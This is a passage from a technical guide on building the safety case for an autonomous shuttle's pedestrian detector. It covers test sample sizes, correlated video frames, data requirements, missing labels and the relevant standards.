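By the final test, the team will have many other results. Bloomfield and colleagues sort such evidence into four layers by source: generic benchmarks, development, simulation and the real environment. They give examples of the evidence available in 2021 and the claims it might support, though they call these claims "rather speculative". The table shows three of these examples. The first two concern YOLOv3, a fast object detector that many developers adapt to their own tasks.

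| Layer | Evidence (2021 figures) | Example claim | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic benchmark | On COCO, YOLOv3 processes at least 20 frames a second with a mean average precision of at least 0.5 | The detector is fast enough on representative hardware | Images per second |
| Development | After training on traffic lights, YOLOv3 has a recall of at least 0.87 and a precision of at least 0.85 | The detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them | Images |
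| Real environment | Test vehicles had 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles | The vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence | Miles |

**Generic benchmarks** can show that ready-made software is of good quality and runs quickly enough. For the shuttle, they help to justify the choice of network, which bears on prior confidence. They cannot support the miss rate, because their images do not resemble the shuttle's route. Even results for the right kind of object may not carry over to another place. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector trained on footage from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision was 0.85 on a German test set and 0.51 on an American one.

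**Development tests** use data for the actual task, so they are more relevant. The claim about traffic lights still depends on two other claims, that the lights in the data are representative and that retraining did not make the generic network worse. The shuttle's developers will also have used these tests' results to improve the detector, so a good result is a reason to proceed to the final test but cannot replace it.

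Simulation lets the team repeat a dangerous scene, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, a thousand times without risk. Bloomfield and colleagues compare several test setups, from fully virtual tests to real hardware fed with artificial scenes, a test track and the open road. Each setup in this series is more realistic than the last, but testers have less control over the conditions and find results harder to repeat.

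*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares simulation with reality for stop signs. In a real drive at 25 miles an hour, with a person partly hiding the sign, the models all failed to detect it, as they had in some simulated drives. The paper treats this drive and another at 10 miles an hour as confirmation that the simulation reflects real performance. Two drives are reasonable evidence that a simulator can reveal which conditions are difficult, but far too few to show that detectors miss signs equally often in the simulator and on the road. The shuttle team should use simulation to look for weaknesses and leave simulated results out of the count.

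**The real environment** includes events that nobody thought to simulate, but records from it may not measure the detector's performance. A disengagement, when the automated system or the safety driver ends automated driving, may result from poor route planning, and a detector failure that another sensor covers may leave no record. The claim of 89 crashes per million miles seems to come from counting every disengagement as a crash, although simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have led to a collision. Bloomfield and colleagues give a rate of about 2 crashes per million miles for conventional cars in the United States, so even a sound bound of 89 would not help the safety argument much.

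The team cannot directly combine a recall of 0.87 with a rate of 89 crashes per million miles. It would first need to know how many images make up an encounter, how misses are spread over those images, how many encounters occur in a mile, and how many misses lead to a crash. Each of these could differ between layers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a hierarchy of models to do the conversion, but they also list the lack of validated models as a defeater and respond in part that the subject needs further research.

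Until such models exist, the miss rate should come from one layer. The shuttle team can record pedestrians on the route with the shuttle's own camera, replay the footage through the installed detector, and count encounters. This test uses real images and can be repeated, but it requires thousands of real encounters.

### How many encounters the test needs

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The probability that it gets through one encounter without a miss is 0.999. For two independent encounters it is 0.999 × 0.999, and for *n* of them it is 0.999ⁿ. The team wants a test so long that a detector this poor would rarely pass, and "rarely" usually means at most 5% of the time:

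0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The test therefore needs 2,995 encounters. If the detector misses nobody, the team has 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This means that a detector with a higher miss rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how confident the team was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

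If the plan allows one miss, the team adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none and finds the *n* that brings the total down to 5%, which is about 4,740. The table continues the calculation and adds the time needed to film the encounters at 200 a day. The last column gives the probability that a detector twice as good as the requirement, with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, passes.

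| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Days of filming | Chance that a detector twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 15 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 24 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 32 | 39% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 39 | 46% |

This good detector would fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. A team that expects a miss rate close to 1 in 2,000 should plan a longer test that allows several misses, or improve the detector first. With a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it would pass the shortest test about 74% of the time.

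The team has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans 2,995 encounters with no misses, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4,740, hoping to see no more. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The same method works for larger tests. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues set a limit of 2 misses in 1,000 for a stop-sign detector and ask for 99.99% confidence that the detector meets it. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 of 100,000 test images on average, but they accept only fewer than 149 misses, to allow for luck in the choice of images.

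Kläs and colleagues also reduce the allowance to account for what the test cannot cover. They assume that the detector fails on every input from outside the operating domain, because such inputs are endlessly varied. If 1 in 2,000 of the shuttle's encounters took place outside its operating domain, for example in unexpected fog, those encounters would use up half of the permitted misses. The miss rate within the domain would then have to be about 1 in 2,000, and a test without misses would need nearly 6,000 encounters to support that rate.

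The detector can also miss one group of people often even when its average miss rate is low. If 30 of the 2,995 encounters involve wheelchair users and the detector misses none of them, the team can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 10 wheelchair users. A stronger claim about them needs a separate test, probably with volunteers.

### A recent argument that counts encounters

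*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework for BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver's attention. One of its examples resembles the shuttle's test. The example has three hypothetical sensors: a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times to detect the person soon enough. Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for clarity, and they are not BMW's results.

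Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability by adding 1 to its misses and 2 to its encounters, then dividing the first total by the second. The results are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Each estimate is the average failure probability given the test results, assuming every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test. With this method, a sensor with no misses still has an estimated failure probability above zero.

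The first estimate, 1 in 1,002, almost exactly matches the shuttle's limit, but it is an average rather than an upper bound, so it does not show that 1,000 encounters are enough. Under the same starting assumption, 1,000 encounters without a miss give a probability of only 63% that the true rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The 95% upper bound is about 3 in 1,000. An author who uses the formula should therefore state whether the result is an estimate or a bound.

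Werling and colleagues use their sensor estimates to calculate how likely an imagined vehicle is to fail to brake for a pedestrian. The vehicle brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails only if at least two miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability of this is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole vehicle would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

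The saving depends on the independence of the sensors, and radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background, according to the paper. The shuttle team has only one camera, so it cannot make this argument. But it can copy the framework's method of obtaining rare encounters. In another example, the testers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a track and draw the details of each run at random from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars. Random selection is better than letting testers choose the details, because they may choose easy ones.

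### Why video frames are not independent trials

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of failure in the next. It gives the same answer whether the 2,995 trials are video frames or separate encounters with pedestrians. At 20 frames a second, however, 2,995 frames amount to two and a half minutes of video, which might show a single family crossing the road. That is too little evidence to support a claim about all the pedestrians encountered in a year.

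Consecutive frames are almost identical, and a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. A person in a dark coat who is hard to detect in one frame will therefore probably be hard to detect in the next. In the safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the vehicle loses track of a stopped car after 9 consecutive missed frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 1 frame in 10 and the misses were independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. A safety case that relied on this number would be unsound, because misses in consecutive frames are correlated.

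Data on tracking show how far from independence real misses can be. Bloomfield and colleagues report results on MOT16, a public benchmark in which software follows 759 objects through 5,919 frames of video. The tracker with the best overall accuracy failed to find about 24% of the objects when each appearance in a frame counts separately. It also "mostly lost" 21.9% of the tracks, which means that it followed the object for less than a fifth of its time in view. (Another tracker mostly lost slightly fewer, 19.0%, but was less accurate overall.)

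If the misses had been independent, an object in view for only ten frames would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being mostly lost, and the chance would have been even lower for most objects in the benchmark, which stay in view for much longer. Instead, more than one in five tracks were mostly lost. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that a detector may miss the same objects repeatedly, and they doubt that looking at several images helps as much as people claim. The results are old and include the tracker's own errors, so they don't show how often a current detector misses objects. They are still a good reason not to multiply miss probabilities across frames.

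*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses the same problem in a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs at airports. The camera supplies 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The system is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Treating the images as independent, Pai calculates that the network can miss the sign in up to 1 image in 10 and still meet that limit.

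With that miss rate and independent images, the system would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000. If the network instead missed the same 1 sign in 10 in every image, the system would fail to confirm all of those signs, about two thousand times as many. The network would meet the limit per image in both cases. Pai accepts that images from one video are not independent, so he uses the calculation only to set the requirement. He wants verification to use correlated images and also check the limit per taxi operation. The shuttle's developers could also set a target per frame, as long as they base the safety claim on a count of encounters.

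Encounters are not perfectly independent either. Students walk to lectures in groups, the same people cross at the same place every morning, and low sun may dazzle the camera for half an hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give similar reasons why failures cluster, such as a sudden change in driving conditions causing a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row.

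In an extreme case, pedestrians always arrive in groups of five, and the detector finds either the whole group or nobody. The 2,995 encounters then count as only 599 independent trials, and a test without misses supports a limit of about 1 in 200. The team can prevent this by counting each group as one encounter and by spreading the filming over many days and hours. If the team sees misses, it should check whether they occurred close together.

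A test without misses doesn't show whether the encounters were independent, because strongly correlated encounters would also often produce a long run of successes. Salako and Zhao find situations in which a test without failures justifies less confidence than a test with some. They also find that assuming independence does not always make a claim too optimistic. The shuttle team should therefore state independence as a side claim and give reasons for it, even after a perfect result.

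### What the calculation depends on

The figure of 2,995 is only as good as several conditions that no formula can check. Kläs and colleagues name three of them: the test data must be unseen, representative and correctly labelled. The full list for the shuttle is longer, and each item needs a place in the safety case:

- **The encounters are representative of the route.** This remains a side claim in the performance argument, with support in the data subcase.
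- **The encounters are independent.** This also remains a side claim, and the data subcase supports it with the dates and times of filming and the rule for counting groups.
- **The labels are correct.** The data subcase has to show this.
- **The test set is untouched.** The competence and process subcase has to show that nobody used the final test footage to train, tune or choose the detector.
- **The team fixed the plan in advance.** The competence and process subcase should include a dated record of the number of encounters, the number of misses allowed and the definition of a miss.
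- **The test harness works.** The harness is the software that replays the footage and scores the detector's reports. The tools subcase has to show that it keeps the frames in order and applies the 7-metre mark correctly.
- **The tested model is the one on the shuttle.** The performance argument states this as a side claim, and the tools subcase supports it with evidence about the conversion and installation of the model. Bloomfield and colleagues require all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so the team cannot add encounters from before a retraining to those from after it.

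## Writing the data subcase

The performance argument depends on the data subcase for the accuracy of the test labels and for evidence that the test encounters are representative and independent. The data subcase also has to cover the footage from which the detector learned. In outline, it looks like this:

- Claim 1: the data are adequate for training and testing the detector in its operating domain.
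  - Argument: divide the data by use.
  - Side claim: no other data affected the detector or the test result.
  - Claim 2: the training data are good enough to produce a detector that is likely to meet its requirement.
    - Claim 3: there is enough source footage, it is diverse, someone has validated it, and it contains the features that the detector needs.
    - Claim 4: the team selected, processed and labelled the footage without making it less suitable.
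  - Claim 5: the final test data are good enough to measure the miss rate.
    - Claim 6: the encounters are representative of the route and independent of one another.
    - Claim 7: the labels omit very few encounters and give the right distances.
    - Claim 8: nobody used the test footage during development. The competence and process subcase supports this.

The side claim needs attention because teams rarely train a network from scratch. Hawkins starts his stop-sign detector from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. The truck's footage is therefore part of the detector's training data, and the subcase should list it even if the team knows little about it.

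The training and test data have separate branches because a good final test will reveal the effects of poor training data but not of poor test data. The team should therefore hold the test labels to a much stricter standard and can tolerate some errors in a large training set.

### From source footage to training data

Claim 3 comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, who ask whether there are enough source data, whether they are adequately diverse and validated, and whether they contain the relevant features. Bloomfield and colleagues say little about how to answer these questions, so the shuttle team has to find its own checks.

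To judge whether it has enough training footage, the team can train the detector on a quarter of the footage, then half, then all of it, and compare the miss rates on development data. If the miss rate is still falling at the last step, more footage would probably help. No formula gives the amount of training footage needed, as one does for test encounters.

Diversity depends on how many different people, days and places the footage contains, so a large collection can still lack it. A hundred thousand frames from one morning contain one kind of light and perhaps eighty people. Where a collection lacks diversity, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding altered or artificial images, as long as training still converges on a solution. Hawkins uses a generative model to add images when he finds too few with heavy rain, and he has people inspect a random sample of the results. Such images have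 limits; for example, darkening a picture taken at noon doesn't add the headlight glare of a winter evening.

Validation means someone has checked the footage and its labels against written rules. The rules have to settle awkward cases in advance, such as a cyclist who has stopped, a reflection in a shop window or a child in a pushchair. Otherwise, two careful labellers will label the same video differently.

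The images must also contain the information the detector needs. With a lens that covers 60 degrees and an image 640 pixels wide, a child one metre tall is about 55 pixels high at 10 metres, which is probably enough, but only 14 pixels high at 40 metres. Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*. They had reduced their camera images to 640 by 480 pixels, and their detector's detections of distant traffic lights were uncertain. They suggest using higher-resolution images.

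Claim 4 is about curation, the work that turns source footage into a usable collection, and each step of it can spoil good footage. Possatti and colleagues cropped their German images from 2,048 to 1,280 pixels wide, which does little harm if the lights that matter are near the middle. The same crop on the shuttle's footage could remove people about to step into the shuttle's path.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the division into training, validation and test sets needs its own justification. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images of each sign for internal testing. If the shuttle team set aside a random 20% of its video frames, almost every test frame would have a near-copy in the training set, taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later. The team should divide the footage by day instead, and keep people who appear every day from dominating both parts.

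### Turning four properties into requirements

"Adequately diverse" is too vague for a reviewer to check. The AMLAS method is a better starting point and lists four properties that data should have. Paterson and colleagues define relevance as the extent to which the data represent the operating environment and the system. Completeness means that all the conditions that matter appear in the data, and balance refers to how many samples each class has. Accuracy means that collection, processing or labelling has not distorted the data.

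Each property of the stop-sign data has an example requirement. For instance, all signs must be of types found on British roads, and there must be equal numbers of every sign in the highway code. The table also gives an example requirement for each property of the shuttle data, with separate requirements for training and test data. The numbers are illustrative.

| Property | Training data | Final test data |
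|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every video comes from the shuttle's model of camera, or from one with which the detector's miss rate is no different. | Every video comes from the shuttle's own camera, at its normal height, on the route. |
| Completeness | At least 100 different people appear in every pair of listed conditions. | Filming took place in every month and at every hour of service. |
| Accuracy | A second search of 2,000 random images finds at most 1% more people. | The labels omit at most 1 in 600 encounters, and distances are right to within 20 centimetres. |
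| Balance | Children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles each make up at least 5% of the people. | The shares of dusk, darkness and rain match a year on the route to within 2 percentage points. |

The completeness requirement refers to pairs because there are soon too many full combinations to manage. Paterson and colleagues list six features for the stop signs, including rain, fog and glare, and ask for samples of each viable combination. There are up to 1,728 combinations for each type of sign. A shorter list for the shuttle might have three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, four kinds of pedestrian, light or dark clothing, and people in full view or partly hidden. That makes 144 combinations but only 77 pairs, and each person in the footage covers ten pairs.

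The training set and the final test set need different balances. Wheelchair users may be 1% of the people on the route, and a detector trained on few examples of them may learn little about them, so the training set should contain a larger share of them than the route does. The final test set has to match the shares on the route, because it is meant to measure the miss rate there.

This conflicts with some published advice. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and should over-represent cases that are difficult but realistic. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a test set with a different mix of cases from the route can give a misleading miss rate. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 2,000 by day and 1 in 200 at dusk, and a tenth of all encounters happen at dusk. Its miss rate on the route is then 0.095%, just inside the limit. If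 half of the test encounters were at dusk, the expected result would be 0.275%, and an acceptable detector would almost certainly fail. If only 2% were at dusk, the expected result would be 0.059%, well below the true rate.

The team therefore needs two collections. One is a fair sample of the route, and only this one counts towards the miss rate. The other is a set of difficult cases with its own pass mark. The shortest test requires 15 days of filming for the fair sample. The team should draw these dates at random from each season rather than film on consecutive days, because footage from three weeks in June does not show November conditions.

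For accuracy, Paterson and colleagues require each box to contain the entire sign, even when something hides part of it. The shuttle's test depends more on distance, since a report counts only if it comes before the 7-metre mark. At 15 km/h, the shuttle covers half a metre in 0.12 seconds. If the labels place the mark half a metre too close to the vehicle, the detector gets two extra frames to find the person, and some late reports will count as successes.

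Hawkins supports the relevance requirement with two pieces of evidence. The development camera has the same resolution as the vehicle's camera and performs comparably, and his team removed images of German signs that don't exist on British roads. But removing irrelevant images doesn't show that the remaining ones are relevant, and measurements of traffic lights suggest that a matching camera isn't enough either.

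### Footage from the wrong place or the wrong weather

Bloomfield and colleagues list four data defeaters: validation data that does not match the application, unaddressed biases, poisoned data, and irrelevant features that dominate the algorithm. Their best evidence for a mismatch is the traffic-light detector by Possatti and colleagues.

The training data for that detector contained about 54,000 labelled lights from 11 German cities and 38,000 from San Diego. Possatti and colleagues tested it on three sets of images not used in training. Its average precision was 85.6% on the German set, 50.6% on the American one and 55.2% on a set from Vitória in Brazil. Possatti and colleagues used the Brazilian footage only for testing, although Bloomfield and colleagues also count it as training data.

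With this correction, the detector's unfamiliarity with Brazilian streets no longer explains the low scores on its own. The American score was even lower than the Brazilian one, although about 41% of the training labels came from San Diego and the images from both countries were taken with the same model of camera. Possatti and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from the lighting, the size of the lights or the quality of the labels. Having footage from the right city in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the data are relevant, and the team has to measure how the detector performs on the actual route.

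Another detector did much better on the same American collection. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a study in which its average precision reached 0.885 after its developers added training images very similar to the test images. Adding footage from Paris helped less. The shuttle could benefit from similar training images because it always drives the same route and can train on footage from it. But a high score on near-copies of the training images may not last into the next month, so the data subcase should state how many days separate the last training video from the first test video.

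Weather can cause as large a drop as geography. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recognition network on a public collection of German signs. It missed 3.33% of the stop signs. The collection had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the network then missed 32.6%.

Their second network marks the railway track and other objects in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its score was the average overlap between the areas it marked and the correct ones. Artificial fog reduced this score from 57.68% to 43.87%.

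Before they added the fog, the railway images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog, so the coverage figure could not show that fog was missing. The same could happen with the shuttle's 77 pairs. A coverage figure measures completeness only against a list, so the subcase needs a separate argument that the list is complete, perhaps from weather records for the campus and a review by people who drive there. Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image is enough to cover a pair, which is why the requirement in the table is for 100 people.

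Sahu and Carlan added synthetic snow and fog to existing images because, they say, they lacked the resources to collect new ones. The size of the drop may partly depend on how the snow was simulated. In another experiment, they added random noise to the railway images and the score fell below 5%, a result that may have little relevance to any real camera. They measure the value of new test images by how far the score falls, so a team that copies the method needs to check that each new condition can occur on its route. For the shuttle, the snow result is a good reason to film in real snow or to exclude snow from the operating domain.

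### How many objects labellers miss

The other main threat to the test data is wrong labels. If someone labels a statue as a person by mistake, the detector looks worse than it is, but the team will investigate the apparent miss and correct the label. A missing label on a real person doesn't prompt an investigation in this way, and missing labels are the most common kind of error.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public collection of street scenes for driving research. Several annotators searched each of 7,481 images for people. Others then answered simple questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real human and what the person was doing, with at least 11 answers to each question. The researchers found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This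 figure includes misplaced boxes, many of which would not affect a test that counts encounters.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, the same group (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four collections and all their classes of object, comparing the original labels with new ones. Their broad count of omissions includes objects of any size that more likely than not belong to the class. Their strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least an 80% probability of belonging to it. The table shows both counts as percentages of the original labels.

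| Collection | Omissions, broad count | Omissions, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% |

The broad figure for KITTI is so high partly because its creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled and marked them "don't care". The strict count is closer to the shuttle's case, since someone within 10 metres is large in the image, but it covers all kinds of object, and the rate for pedestrians may differ. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that correcting 97 KITTI images by hand added 430 boxes, 425 around cars and only three around pedestrians.

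Using more annotators did not eliminate missing labels. Experts who reviewed a sample of the new labels found that they still missed 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI. These gaps remained because, in the procedure of Penquitt and colleagues, eleven people judged each object only after someone had marked it in the first stage. For the shuttle's test labels, searching the video again would therefore help more than collecting more votes on the people already found.

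The 2026 study also shows that a detector's score can be inflated when the training and test labels share the same omissions. Two detectors trained on the original KITTI labels had mean average precisions of 78.5% and 74.7% against those labels, but only 27.3% and 26.7% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and overtook both. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the first two were biased towards the original data. They had apparently learned to ignore the objects that the labellers had left out, which raised their scores against the original test labels. This is an extreme case, as most rankings in the other collections changed little, but a company that labels both the training and test sets for the shuttle could cause a milder version of the same problem.

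Software can find some of the errors. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that flags suspicious labels on traffic-sign images for people to check, then saves the result as evidence for an assurance case. The procedure suits datasets in which every image has one label. Finding a person who has no label is harder. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tried was the simplest. It collects every detection that matches no label, and the most confident ones are checked first. On KITTI, this found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of the flagged cases were real errors. In the 2025 study of pedestrians, the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

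All these methods start from a detector's output. If the shuttle team uses its own detector to look for missing labels, it will find the people whom the labellers missed but the detector found. It will not find the people whom both missed, and their absence from the labels is what makes the miss rate wrong.

### What missing labels do to the miss rate

Suppose 1,000 people come close to the shuttle in the test footage, and the labellers overlook 20 (2%). The detector misses 0.1% of the labelled people and 30% of the unlabelled ones.

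| | People | Misses | Does the test count the misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 980 | about 1 | Yes |
| Without labels | 20 | 6 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | about 7 | |

The measured miss rate is 0.1%, which appears to meet the requirement. The true rate is about 0.7%, seven times the limit. In general, if *u* is the share of people without labels, *m* is the measured miss rate and *d* is the detector's miss rate for people without labels, then:

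true miss rate = (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u* × *d* = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.007

The 2% is in line with the strict counts for KITTI and Pascal VOC, although those counts are for single images. Labellers should miss fewer people in video, where they can see a person approach over many frames. The 30% is an assumption, and none of these studies measures it for pedestrians near a vehicle. It should certainly be higher than the ordinary miss rate, because whatever hides a person from the labeller, such as a dark coat or a parked van, also makes detection harder.

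More footage with the same labellers would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

The detector finds 14 of the 20 unlabelled people, and the test counts these detections as false alarms. These false alarms are the one visible sign of the missing labels, so the team should check every apparent false alarm in the final test before it accepts the miss rate. If 14 are real people, the labellers overlooked at least those 14, and probably others whom the detector also missed.

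Jöckel and colleagues recommend that, after correcting the data, a team estimate how many faults remain and account for them in the test result. The team can use the formula to do this. Suppose the shuttle team reserves half of the permitted misses, or 0.05% of encounters, for people without labels. If the detector misses 30% of these people, the labels can omit at most 1 encounter in 600, the figure in the table of requirements. If the team can't justify the 30%, it should assume that the detector misses all of them, and the limit becomes 1 in 2,000. Either way, the measured miss rate must be at most 1 in 2,000, which doubles the required length of a test without misses.

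The team needs a separate test to show that the labels omit so few people. The team could ask volunteers to walk past the shuttle at recorded times, mix this footage with the rest, and check whether the labellers mark every volunteer. By the same calculation as for the final test, about 1,800 volunteer encounters without an omission would support a limit of 1 omission in 600 with 95% confidence.

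A second labeller is cheaper but provides weaker evidence. If two labellers each overlooked 2% of people independently, both would overlook only 1 in 2,500. But a person who is hard to see is hard for both to see, so the real figure will be higher. A second source of information that doesn't depend on visible light would be better. A laser scanner, fitted to the shuttle only while the team films, would record most people within 10 metres whatever they were wearing. Someone could then compare every object it recorded with the video.

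Careful labelling is practical at this scale. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) used an average of 104 seconds of annotators' time to draw each box and 125 seconds to decide what it contained, not counting the removal of duplicates. At that rate, labelling one box for each of 2,995 encounters would take about 190 hours. Labelling a box in each of an encounter's 14 frames would take nearly 2,700 hours in total, which is another reason to label encounters rather than frames.

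### Bias, irrelevant features and poisoning

The other three defeaters on the list need different answers for the training data and the test data.

**Bias** here means a systematic difference between the people or conditions in the data and those on the route. If the team films only on weekdays in term time, it will record many students and few children. The team can correct for this in the training set by adding extra footage of children. In the test set, extra footage of children would distort the average, so the team has to film at weekends and during holidays too. The separate tests for wheelchair users and other small groups belong in the set of difficult cases.

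**Irrelevant features** can influence a detector. For example, it may have learned to associate pavement with people, and a fair sample from the route may not reveal this. Bloomfield and colleagues propose comparing test results and the distributions of features. The shuttle team can also change one thing at a time. It might film the same volunteer, in the same clothes and at the same distance, on the pavement, on the grass and in the middle of the road. If the detector takes longer to find the volunteer on the grass, the background matters more than it should.

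**Poisoning** is deliberate tampering with the data. Someone with access to the training footage could add images in which people wearing a certain yellow badge are unlabelled, so that the detector learns to ignore anyone who wears it. The final test would not reveal this unless someone in the test footage wore the badge, so poisoning is an exception to the principle that a good final test measures whatever harm the training data have done.

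The claim that nobody has poisoned the training data supports both the prior confidence and the step from the test to the route, and the author should mark it at that step. Bloomfield and colleagues name poisoning as a defeater, but their summary of possible mitigations doesn't include any for it. The team can at least record where each video came from and who could change it, and store a digital fingerprint of every file so that it can detect later changes. These measures do not help if a supplier delivers poisoned footage. The shuttle team can reduce that risk by filming its own route and having its own staff check a random sample of the supplier's labels, though the check could miss a small amount of poisoned data.

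The data subcase has to address more than these four defeaters. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2025) argues that data should be a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, alongside hardware and software. The guidance lists accidents in which wrong or misused data may have played a part, including aircraft that tried to take off from the wrong runway. Its process has four phases: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, and evaluate and treat them. It also includes a questionnaire about a supplier's maturity in handling data, which the shuttle team could send to its labelling company.

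For the second phase, the guidance provides guidewords, short prompts that help a team imagine what could go wrong. Sahu and Carlan mention a version of this technique for computer vision. In their example, applying the guideword "more" to the parameter of light source intensity leads the team to consider overexposed objects. On the campus, that could be a person in a white coat under a floodlight. Each plausible problem becomes a defeater in the subcase or a new entry in the list of conditions.

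### What standards and the law ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is the standard most relevant to the shuttle. As Hawkins explains, it requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering and creation through safety analysis, verification and validation to maintenance. They must identify the properties of the data that affect safety, analyse how the data might fall short, and find the root causes. They must then write requirements that prevent or mitigate each shortcoming, and trace these to the system's safety requirements.

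The specification requires four kinds of document: the lifecycle, evidence from each of its phases, the safety analyses and the dataset requirements. These fit easily into the data subcase. The safety analyses supply defeaters, and the dataset requirements correspond to the table for the shuttle. But none of the requirements Hawkins lists contains a number. A team could produce all four documents and still accept labels that omit 2% of pedestrians if it hadn't calculated how those omissions affect the miss rate.

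The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. It has parts on terminology, quality measures, management requirements, processes and governance. The part on measures can help a team define terms such as completeness consistently, but the team still has to decide which values are safe for its product.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. That qualification is realistic, because careful relabelling by many annotators still left omissions in all four public collections. Providers must also look for biases and gaps in the data, and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

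As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 10 directly to motor vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules. Instead, the European Commission must take requirements like those in Article 10 into account when it writes future rules for those vehicles. If the shuttle is one of them, its makers have no direct duty under Article 10, but their data subcase would already contain most of the evidence a similar rule would require.

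## Writing the competence and process subcase

Two claims behind the shuttle's test result still need support: that nobody used the final test footage to develop the detector, and that the team fixed its test plan in advance. Both are about what people did, so they belong in the competence and process subcase. This subcase also gives reasons to expect that the training would produce a good detector. A weak version might look like this:

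- Claim 1: the process for developing the detector is adequate.
  - Evidence: the company's quality management certificate.
  - Evidence: the development plan, version 1.2.
  - Evidence: the data scientists' degree certificates.
  - Evidence: attendance records from a two-day course on functional safety.

None of the four documents records what anyone did to this detector. The certificate covers the company as a whole, the plan describes intentions, and the other two show what people have studied. All four could be genuine even if a data scientist had tuned the detector on the final test footage.

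A better starting point is the three-part claim by Bloomfield and colleagues that the process was adequate, competent staff followed it, and it produced the right results. In this subcase, "the right results" can mean that each step produced the output the process required, such as a data split in which no filming day appears in more than one set.

### Who has to be competent, and at what

British safety engineers call people who are fit to do safety-related work "suitably qualified and experienced personnel", or SQEP. Operators of UK nuclear sites, for example, must allow only such people to carry out duties that could affect safety. Bloomfield and colleagues include SQEP among the inputs to a hazard analysis. The word "suitably" matters because an expert in railway signalling may never have trained a neural network.

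IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires organisations to ensure that everyone responsible for such a system is competent for their duties, and to document this. ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, requires each person to have skills and qualifications that match their responsibilities. Neither standard specifies what a data scientist or a labeller should know, so the shuttle team has to set its own requirements.

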